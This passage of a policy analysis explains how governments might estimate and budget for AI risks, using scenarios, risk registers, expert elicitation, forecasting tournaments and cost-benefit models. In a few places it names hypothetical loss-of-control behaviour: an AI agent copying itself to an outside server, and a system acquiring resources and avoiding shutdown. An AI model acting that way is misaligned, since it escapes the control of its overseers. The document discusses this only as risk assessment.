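| Progress stalls | Tasks that take a person hours, but unreliably | Detailed prompts, background information and checking |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take hours or days | Clear tasks, guidance and review of important decisions |
| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take a month | General direction and limits |
| Progress accelerates | Cognitive tasks at or above human level | Broad goals, which the systems can revise themselves |

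Hobbs and colleagues considered all four scenarios plausible on evidence up to October 2025. They assigned no probabilities, and the experts they consulted had little confidence that they could predict the pace of progress. AI has kept improving since then, so progress can no longer halt at the October 2025 level, though it could still stall at a higher one. Britain's Government Office for Science also published updated scenarios in 2026, *AI Scenarios 2030*, which it hopes departments will use as a shared starting point for developing and testing policies. Like Hobbs and colleagues, the office stresses that its scenarios are not predictions.

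Knowing that four very different futures are all plausible does not tell a minister how much to spend on any of them, but scenarios can help show what experts disagree about. In the example of the ministry with €0.5bn, the experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Some may expect AI progress to slow while others expect it to accelerate. If the ministry asks each expert for a probability under each scenario, it can separate disagreement about the pace of AI from disagreement about how dangerous a given level of AI would be.

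### Dark speculation

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a deliberate effort to imagine more of the possible catastrophes and then estimate the losses from them, because nobody can assign a probability to an event that nobody has thought of. The paper divides catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who study only the first group easily assume that nothing worse than the worst past disaster can happen, a mistake the writer Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem.

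Terrorism insurance provides the precedent. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, American insurers must estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning and scatters radioactive caesium. The scenario specifies the bomb's size, the wind's speed and direction, and the neighbourhoods downwind. This detail lets insurers check which of their policies cover buildings in the affected area and estimate the cost of property damage, interrupted business and medical care for workers.

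Carpenter and colleagues sketch a similar scenario for AI, in which a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent, makes it in a laboratory and spreads it on the New York subway, where 5,000 passengers travel in the contaminated cars. They want such narratives to include points where a different action would have prevented the disaster, so policymakers can see where to intervene.

An agency would write the scenario and send it to underwriters, the specialists who assess and price risks for insurers. The underwriters would estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost, while tracking real incidents. The agency would combine their figures with those for harms that have already occurred, publish the result and start again with a new scenario.

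If λ is the expected number of such events per year and ξ is the average loss from each, the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. Suppose, with invented figures, that underwriters expect a subway attack of this kind once in 200 years, at a cost of €10bn. Then λ is 0.005 and the expected loss is €50m a year. An analyst who looked only at past events would estimate zero. The paper also allows for analysts who imagine some new events themselves and so capture a fraction π of the risk. If π is 0.2, the analyst's estimate is €10m a year, €40m below the underwriters'.

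The underwriters' figure may be wrong, and there is no real event to check it against. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this, but their main model assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. If so, the errors make the estimate less precise without pushing it up or down. However, underwriters who read the same alarming articles may all err in the same direction. Carpenter and colleagues call this possibility "hyperanxiety" and recommend keeping the people who write scenarios independent of those who price them. This prevents scenario writers from defending their own stories with high probabilities, but it does not help if both groups share the same fears.

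The insurance precedent also covers only half of the method, since American insurers have to estimate how much the Atlanta bomb would cost them but not how likely it is. They can estimate losses reasonably well because they have data on the value of buildings and the cost of medical care. For a first AI catastrophe, most of the disagreement is about how likely it is (λ). Expected losses also can be added up only if the scenarios do not overlap. An agency that added the expected losses from 20 versions of the subway attack would count much the same danger 20 times.

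### What a national risk register leaves out

Many harms that officials have already identified end up in a national risk register. The British government published its latest on 14 July 2026, as the public version of a classified assessment. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the register contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes, and score its impact and likelihood from 1 to 5. The five likelihood scores correspond to probabilities of below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%, over two years for malicious acts and five years for everything else. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood.

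AI does not go through this process as a risk in its own right. The register covers acute risks, which are sudden events such as floods. The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, one that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life, and assesses it in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. The analysis covers 26 such risks and gives none of them a likelihood score, on the grounds that conventional probability assessments are less effective for long-running problems. Its chapter on AI discusses bias, fraud, disinformation, job losses, cyberattacks and bioweapons, among other things, but does not mention loss of control.

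The government connects the two documents by requiring the officials responsible for each acute risk to show, whenever it updates the register, how chronic risks such as AI make that risk worse. This works for biological misuse because the register already includes chemical and biological attacks that AI could make easier. It works less well for loss of control, which would be a new kind of event and has no obvious entry in the register.

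A member of Parliament asked in February 2026 whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister, Jarvis (2026), did not promise that it would. Jarvis replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the science department's own AI risk register included such scenarios. In July, the government added seven risks to the national register, including cyberattacks on water infrastructure and police systems (Defence Online, 2026). The additions it described did not include loss of control.

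The risk would be hard to score because the ministry's range of 0.1% to 10% over five years runs from a likelihood of 1 to 4 on the British scale. Officials would have to choose a single score, which would hide the disagreement, or leave the risk off the matrix. There is a case for leaving it off, since the government prepares for consequences that many risks share. A plan for a national power cut would be just as useful if an AI system had caused the power cut, but the plan would not help anyone regain control of the system.

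### Hit rates and common failures

There is little evidence on how often horizon scans turn out to be right. *Looking back from the horizon*, by the consultancy Firetail, revisits six signals from a 2015 scan of the chemical sciences that Firetail had supported. Six signals are too few for a meaningful hit rate, especially when a firm is assessing its own work. But Firetail usefully points out that a signal can be right about a trend and wrong about its speed, its scale or the people it affects. Anyone calculating a hit rate has to decide whether such cases count as hits.

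Britain's risk register included a pandemic before Covid-19, but the worst-case scenario assumed influenza, as the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) acknowledges. A researcher who saw "pandemic" on the old register might count it as a success, although officials had prepared for a different disease. Planners now consider all five routes by which a disease can spread.

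A simple count of which warnings came true would treat a warning as a false alarm if the harm was successfully prevented. For example, conservation scanners warned about unregulated fishing in the central Arctic, which governments then partly averted through international agreements, according to Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025). Mongabay considers the purpose of a scan to be preparedness, not accuracy. That is reasonable, but preparedness can also be measured, for instance by checking whether anyone changed a plan because of a scan.

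A hit rate also omits the harms that a scan missed. Suppose scanners list 150 issues over ten years and 50 of them become important, a hit rate of one in three. If 200 important issues emerged in that time, the scanners found only a quarter of them. A ministry has more reason to worry about the 150 important issues they missed than about the 100 listed issues that did not become important.

Scanners could miss fewer harms by listing more, but officials can't act on an unlimited number. Fraunhofer ISI's *Scan of scans* collected 64 technology scans from 2020 to 2025. If each had named 15 issues, as the conservation panel does, an official would have 960 to read, many of them duplicates. AI agents can now produce candidate risks far faster than experts can assess them, so experts' time is scarcer than ideas. A fixed limit on the final list, like the conservation panel's 15, forces a panel to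 choose among the candidates.

Vivid scenarios can take attention away from dull ones. Carpenter and colleagues favour "thick" narratives, whose detail makes losses easier to estimate. But each added detail makes a story easier to picture and less likely, because more things have to happen together. A bomb at one particular corner in Atlanta is much less likely than a bomb somewhere in the United States. Underwriters therefore need to estimate the probability of the whole class of similar events, and the agency should make them price some dull scenarios too. In July 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. Britain added "digital resilience failure" to its register two years later, citing the lessons of that outage. Nobody has shown that more dramatic risks had kept it off the list, but a scan that includes dull failures might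 find the next one before it happens.

A scan can also find a real warning sign that no office is responsible for acting on. In Britain, each risk on the national register has a lead department, which must assess it and make sure plans exist. But a report that an AI agent had copied itself to an outside server might concern the science department, the police or the officials who manage national emergencies, and each could reasonably assume another was dealing with it. Jarvis told Parliament which register contains the loss-of-control scenarios, but not who would have to act if one began to happen.

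## Estimating the probability of harms with no track record

A minister whose office is responsible for a harm such as loss of control will want to know how likely it is. Skilled forecasters like to start from past cases. One forecaster interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* begins most forecasts with historical data, from budget records to environmental measurements. There is no such data for loss of control, so officials have to ask people for their judgement.

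Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking experts to estimate these probabilities. The main methods are Delphi rounds, forecasting tournaments and performance-weighted judgement. Each can correct some of the errors in people's guesses, but experts still have no past cases on which to base their estimates.

### Delphi rounds

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions separately and give their reasons. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and let the experts revise. They repeat this for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing.

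Anonymity in a Delphi study makes it easier for a junior researcher to disagree with a famous one. Sharing reasons also exposes disagreements that are only about words, as when one expert counts AI-assisted plagiarism as fraud and another doesn't. But the method cannot correct a mistake the whole panel shares. Answers may also converge because people drift towards the middle without having learned anything.

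*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause over the next five years. The researchers defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

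| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1m | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1m to $100m | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100m to $10bn | Authoritarian takeover |
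| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100bn | Global democratic collapse |

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The table shows the averages for some of the risks the panel thought most likely to lead to catastrophe. Misalignment, the risk closest to loss of control, covers AI systems that pursue goals that conflict with human ones.

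| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |
| Misalignment | 17% | 9% |

The experts' estimates of the risk from misalignment fell by roughly half when they assumed sensible policy, but this drop reflects optimism about policy in general and is weak evidence for the effect of any particular programme. The researchers described the mitigations in one sentence, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

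Officials also cannot combine the 18 risks into one total. Saeri and colleagues warn against treating the risks as independent, because catastrophes are likely to be correlated. Under that assumption, if each risk had a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The categories overlap too, so a single AI-designed bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

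The study also asked all 272 experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their expertise. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27%, and also ranked near the top for severity. Overreliance on AI came eighth among the concerns but only 20th for severity. Some experts may have been reacting to publicity about risks they had not studied. Others may have cared about something the severity scale leaves out, such as people gradually becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots. Officials who ask experts what worries them most will therefore get a different list than if they ask which risks could do the most damage.

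### Forecasting tournaments

A forecasting tournament scores people's probabilities against what happens. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens, while someone who gives it a 20% chance scores 0.64. Over many questions, forecasters also score better if they are well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

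Brier scores work badly for rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 0.1% chance, another gives it 1%, and it doesn't happen. Their scores are 0.000001 and 0.0001, both almost perfect, although their probabilities differ tenfold.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and asked about AI, nuclear war and pandemics, with some questions reaching to 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised it, the participants were 89 specialists and 80 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-range questions, mostly about world politics. Because the longest-range forecasts could not be scored in time to award prizes, the organisers also tried paying people for persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would say. Predicting opinions correctly shows that a person understands the other side,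 but the whole group may still be wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, from any cause, at 20%, while the median superforecaster put it at 9%. For human extinction, the figures were 6% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

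Neither group is an obvious authority. Specialists know the subject, but people who are already worried are more likely to become specialists in catastrophe. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes such risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half the specialists also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The superforecasters had better forecasting records, but only on questions about the next two years or so. Estimates for different dangers were also correlated, so people who were more worried about AI tended to be more worried about nuclear war. Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore be about how fragile the world is in general.

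Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Some participants blamed the format, which relied on written comments that could go unanswered for a week.

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a more intensive approach with 22 people. It reports that the concerned group put the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. In *#200*, a podcast interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said that participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but converged very little.

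Both groups thought AI had about a 90% chance of surpassing humans in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing, which matters a great deal to a ministry with a five-year budget.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. They expected the best of these to narrow the gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. One question was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely, but said it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, which would still be far below the concerned group's.

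### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the original tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes AI progress as the main surprise. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and specialists 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

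These four results are thin evidence that officials should also trust the specialists about AI catastrophe, because the same advances in language models drove all four, and predicting what AI can do differs from predicting what damage it will cause. Specialists also made larger mistakes elsewhere. They expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

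Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat members of the public, but they did not beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably because individual errors partly cancelled out, but the median did not beat the trend rule either. Officials who want to estimate next year's level of fraud should therefore start by extending the trend, but they cannot do this for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

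The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their views of long-term risk, so accuracy has so far given no reason to prefer either the worried participants or the unworried ones.

### Weighting experts by performance

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that uses such records directly, and analysts have applied it to nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. Experts first answer "seed" questions whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For each question, the experts give a middle estimate and a range they are 90% sure contains the true value.

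The analysts then score the experts in two ways. The calibration score measures whether an expert's ranges contain the true value as often as they should, which is about 18 times for 20 questions. The information score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could always be right by giving very wide ones. The analysts multiply the two scores to decide how much weight to give each expert's answers on the question of interest, and badly calibrated experts may get none.

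Suppose a ministry asks three experts for the probability of an AI disaster. The first says 1%, the second 12% and the third 5%, so the simple average is 6%. On the seed questions, the second expert's ranges contained the true value only nine times out of 20, so that expert gets no weight. The other two were well calibrated, but the first gave narrower ranges and gets a weight of 75%, leaving 25% for the third. The weighted average is 2%.

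Weighting experts by their accuracy on seed questions corrects for overconfidence and stops the most famous or talkative expert from dominating. But it depends on seed questions that resemble the real one. A ministry could write good ones about fraud, such as how much money banks refunded to victims last year. For loss of control, it could ask about benchmark scores or reported incidents, but an expert might predict those well and still misjudge a catastrophe. This is a serious problem because specialists and superforecasters in the tournament were about equally accurate on short-range questions, so weighting the groups by that accuracy would have left most of their disagreement in place.

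### What the percentages depend on

Published probabilities of AI catastrophe often refer to different events.

| Who gave the estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues' panel | Over 1 million deaths, over $100bn lost, or comparable harm from misalignment | Five years from late 2025 | 17% |
| Forecasting tournaments | AI kills at least 800 million people | By 2030 | 0.01–0.35% |
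| Tournament superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 2.13% |
| Concerned group of the 22 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group of the 22 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.12% |

Saeri and colleagues cite the 0.01–0.35% range and say their own definition of catastrophe was more lenient. The 2.13% figure comes from the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, which also gives the superforecasters' 0.01% estimate for 2030. A person could consistently believe that AI has a 17% chance of causing $100bn of damage and a 0.1% chance of killing 800 million people.

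The financial threshold of $100bn is especially low. The study describes a loss of this size as "economic collapse", but it is only about a thousandth of the world's annual output. In the example of the ministry with €0.5bn, AI-assisted fraud costs one country €20bn over five years. Five such countries would together lose €100bn, so a demonstrated harm could count as a catastrophe without anything unprecedented happening. The disaster that the ministry fears would cost €2 trillion, about 20 times the threshold, so the ministry cannot use the panel's 17% as its *p*.

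The researchers first set the threshold at $10bn, but raised it after a pilot test because some of the harms already exceeded that amount every year. If they had kept the lower threshold, the reported chances of catastrophe would probably have been higher, even with the same beliefs about AI.

The answer format can also affect the estimates. Even with mitigations, the panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, including exposure to toxic content, which one panellist thought unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Psychologists have found that people dividing probability among listed options tend towards equal shares, which here would be 20% for each of the five levels. That tendency may have raised the figures for the least likely catastrophes.

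A survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament found a much larger effect. People who stated the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting under the announcement, expected the effect to be smaller among specialists and superforecasters but had no measurement of it.

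Small changes in wording can also produce contradictory forecasts. The essay *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for AI matching humans on all tasks, but 2116 for the full automation of human labour. The 69-year gap is hard to explain, since machines that could do every task should also be able to do every job.

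Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the event, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. People who choose to attend such an event are not typical of the public. Expert panels have a milder version of this problem, since researchers who worry about AI are probably more willing to answer three rounds of questions about it. Only 20% of the 826 invited experts whom Saeri and colleagues could track took part.

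### How quickly estimates go out of date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes estimates of when AI will be able to take over AI research. Many experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe depend on such dates.

The group revised its views repeatedly during 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, *AI 2027*. They later raised that figure to 75%. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made only slight changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and felt "somewhat more confident" because their methods had improved.

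Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

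The main reason was a report on progress at Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. That share of the 90% increase is 72%, which implies an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 times. Under the most aggressive version of the group's August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

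The new figure is uncertain. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that METR's estimate of the overall speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions. With the same 80% share, the AI-driven part would range from about 1.1 to 2.5 times. METR's public report also omits the evidence for an important step, its judgement that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

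Forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence, so the revision reflects well on the group. But its August forecasts were a poor guide to how much its views could change by November. Saeri and colleagues' panel finished its work a year before this revision. The 2022 tournament, whose long-range estimates still circulate, closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Asking experts for a probability under each scenario, instead of one overall figure, also makes their estimates easier to update. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30% chance of superhuman AI researchers within five years, and a 5% chance of a disaster in that period if they arrive. If a disaster is impossible without them, its overall probability is 1.5%. If the expert then raises the first figure to 80%, the overall probability rises to 4%, although the expert's view of how dangerous such AI would be has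 not changed. Officials can revise the first figure as capabilities improve without reopening the argument about the second.

### Reading a probability of this kind

An official should read such an estimate as a summary of what certain people believed on a certain date. Karger points out that when legislators debate AI risk, they already assume the risk is large enough to matter, usually without saying how large. A written estimate at least lets others see and challenge that assumption.

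The ministry should first describe the event it wants to estimate, such as "Before the end of 2031, an AI system outside anyone's control causes at least €2 trillion of damage, if the government takes no further action." It should then ask specialists and forecasters with good records how likely this is, requesting percentages from some and odds from others. If the answers differ greatly between formats, the respondents probably don't have stable views about probabilities this small.

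It should also keep the individual answers, because an average can hide disagreement within the panel. If nine experts say 0.1% and a tenth says 10%, the mean is about 1.1% and the median is 0.1%. Saeri and colleagues report means, while the tournament's headline figures are medians, which is another reason not to compare them directly.

Differences between risks within one study are more informative than the exact percentages because the same people used the same scale, but only large differences mean much. Saeri and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 17% to 26%, and the interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15% to 28%, so the half-point difference between their averages does not justify funding one before the other. The intervals show only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, and do not account for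 the possibility that such experts are all wrong in the same direction.

Karger also thinks that policymakers find it easier to rely on analysts who explain how something would happen than on a bare number from a group of strangers. This preference is reasonable because policymakers can check some of the explanation. If an expert's 10% estimate depends on AI agents being able to rent computers without an identity check, a ministry can have someone test whether this is possible.

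Waiting will not quickly settle which estimate is right. Suppose an official thinks the true probability of a disaster within five years is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. Five years without a disaster would lower the official's confidence in the higher figure only from 50% to about 47%, because even a 10% risk usually doesn't materialise. The ministry will have to set its next budget before most of the disagreement is resolved.

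## Ranking harms by expected value

Expected-value reasoning lets a ministry set a budget without first settling which expert is right. An official lists a programme's possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds the results:

EV = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ

A programme with a 30% chance of saving €10m and a 70% chance of saving nothing has an expected value of €3m. A government that funded many such programmes would save an average of about €3m per programme, although no single programme would save that amount.

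According to Saeri and colleagues, the international standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. That can waste money, because there may be no known way to reduce the largest harm. A programme that cuts €100bn of expected harm by 0.1% prevents €100m, while one that halves €1bn of expected harm prevents €500m. Policymakers should therefore allocate budgets according to how much harm each programme would prevent.

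### The steps of a cost-benefit ranking

Cost-benefit analysis applies this reasoning to public spending. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026*, the British government's guidance on appraisal, sets out the usual steps. Officials define several options, including carrying on as before, and list each option's costs and benefits to everyone living in the country over a set period, such as ten years for a regulation. They value each effect in money where they can and describe the rest in numbers or words. They also correct for optimism bias, the tendency to underestimate costs and overestimate benefits.

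Economists value prevented deaths using the value of a statistical life. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10m, and the group could expect one fewer death, so the value of a statistical life is $10m. US agencies use figures of about this size, as the economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). In the example of the ministry with €0.5bn, the €2 trillion disaster might consist of 150,000 deaths, valued at €10m each, and €500bn of other damage.

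Discounting then reduces the weight of later costs and benefits. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets a standard rate of 3.5% a year for the first 30 years, so £1,000 of benefit counts as £842 if it arrives in five years and £356 if it arrives in 30. Two percentage points reflect an expectation that people will be richer and will value an extra pound less. Half a point reflects impatience, and the last point allows for catastrophes and other unpredictable risks. The rate for effects on health and life is 1.5%, because an extra year of life doesn't lose value as people get richer.

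### Solving the ministry's example

If *p* is the probability of the disaster over five years, the catastrophe programme is worth *p* × €200bn. That equals the fraud programme's €2bn when *p* is 1%, and covers the catastrophe programme's €0.5bn cost when *p* is 0.25%. Between those two probabilities, the catastrophe programme is worth more than it costs, but the money would do more good against fraud.

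The experts' estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, so the ministry has to decide how much weight to give each end of the range.

| Weight on *p* = 0.1% | Weight on *p* = 10% | Average *p* | Value of catastrophe programme | Better programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.09% | €2.18bn | Catastrophe |
| 95% | 5% | 0.595% | €1.19bn | Fraud |

The ranking changes when the weight on the higher figure passes about 9%. These probabilities come from expert elicitation, which is far too imprecise to distinguish a weight of 10% from one of 5%. With a 10% weight on the higher figure, €2bn of the €2.18bn expected harm comes from the possibility that the most worried experts are right.

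The ranking can also depend on how officials combine expert opinions. In the panel described earlier, only one expert in ten gives the high figure, so the catastrophe programme ranks first if officials use the mean estimate but does not cover its cost if they use the median. If each expert is equally likely to be right, expected value requires the mean, which gives one outlying expert great influence over the budget.

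Splitting the money never has the highest expected value in this example, because each programme's benefit is proportional to its funding. Real programmes usually have diminishing returns. If the first €0.25bn produced 70% of each programme's benefit, then under the 90% and 10% weights an even split would be worth €2.93bn, more than either programme alone. A ministry that cares only about expected value can therefore have good reason to fund both.

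### How likely a harm must be for action to pay

Break-even analysis calculates how likely a harm would have to be for a measure to justify its cost. This break-even probability is the cost of the measure divided by the loss it would prevent if the harm were certain. For the catastrophe programme, that is €0.5bn divided by €200bn, or 0.25%. Officials then need to judge only whether *p* is above or below 0.25%, which is easier than agreeing on its exact value.

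The result depends just as much on how well the programme works, and the ministry may know little about that either.

| Cut in the probability of disaster | *p* at which the programme covers its cost | *p* at which it matches the fraud programme |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.25% | 1% |
| One hundredth | 2.5% | 10% |
| One thousandth | 25% | 100% |

American regulators have used this method for security rules, because they can estimate what a rule costs but not how many attacks it will prevent. One such rule required travellers entering the United States by land from Canada or Mexico to carry a passport or similar document. In *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2008), Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette examined the rule using an insurance-industry model's estimate that terrorism would cost the country $2.7bn to $5.2bn a year on average. The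 rule had to reduce those losses by 7% to 13% to pay for itself, or by 14% to 26% if the true risk was half as large. Officials could then ask border and intelligence staff whether document checks would plausibly reduce losses by that much.

Break-even analysis can also expose overspending. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), John Mueller and Mark Stewart calculated that the increase in American homeland security spending since 2001 would have to prevent 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, to justify its cost. Each would have to be like the car bomb that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010. Policymakers can doubt that the spending prevents so many attacks without having a precise estimate of the terrorist threat.

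A measure can pass a break-even test and still not be the best use of the money. If *p* is 0.5%, the ministry's catastrophe programme is worth twice its cost but only half as much as the fraud programme. An official who sees only the break-even result for one programme could fund it and leave a better one unfunded.

### Jones's model of spending on existential risk

Jones applies cost-benefit reasoning to a whole economy. In the model, one typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. The risk arrives once, after a set number of years. Spending reduces it with diminishing returns and can't eliminate it.

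In Jones's baseline case, the risk is 1% over ten years and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, reducing the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones values a life at $10m and gives no weight to future generations. He finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

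| Assumption changed | Optimal spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A future population as large as today's also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including an initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly those in which the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, an initial risk of 0.1%, the ministry's lowest estimate, would justify spending nothing. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put the minimum at 1% of American GDP, or more than $310bn a year.

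The baseline result does not fit the paper's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, using Jones's figure of $85,000 for annual GDP per person. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10m a life. The mismatch arises because the equations include the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If all ten years count and the other baseline assumptions stay the same, the first dollar buys about 42 cents of benefit, so the best amount to spend is zero unless the initial risk exceeds roughly 2.4%. The simulations use the same equations, so their averages are also too high.

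Spending on AI safety could still be a good investment. Jones's baseline assumes that spending over $31 trillion, a full year of American GDP, would cut the risk by only a quarter. The ministry's example assumes that €0.5bn would cut it by a tenth. Neither assumption rests on evidence, and the difference between them affects the result far more than whether the risk is 1% or 2%. If a few cheap measures work much better than Jones assumes, governments should fund them even if spending several per cent of GDP would be wasteful.

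Another economist, Lashkari, questions different parts of the model in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, pointing out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops, so their cost may include lost benefits from AI. Lashkari also asks whether the harm of human extinction equals the sum of all individual deaths or should be valued differently.

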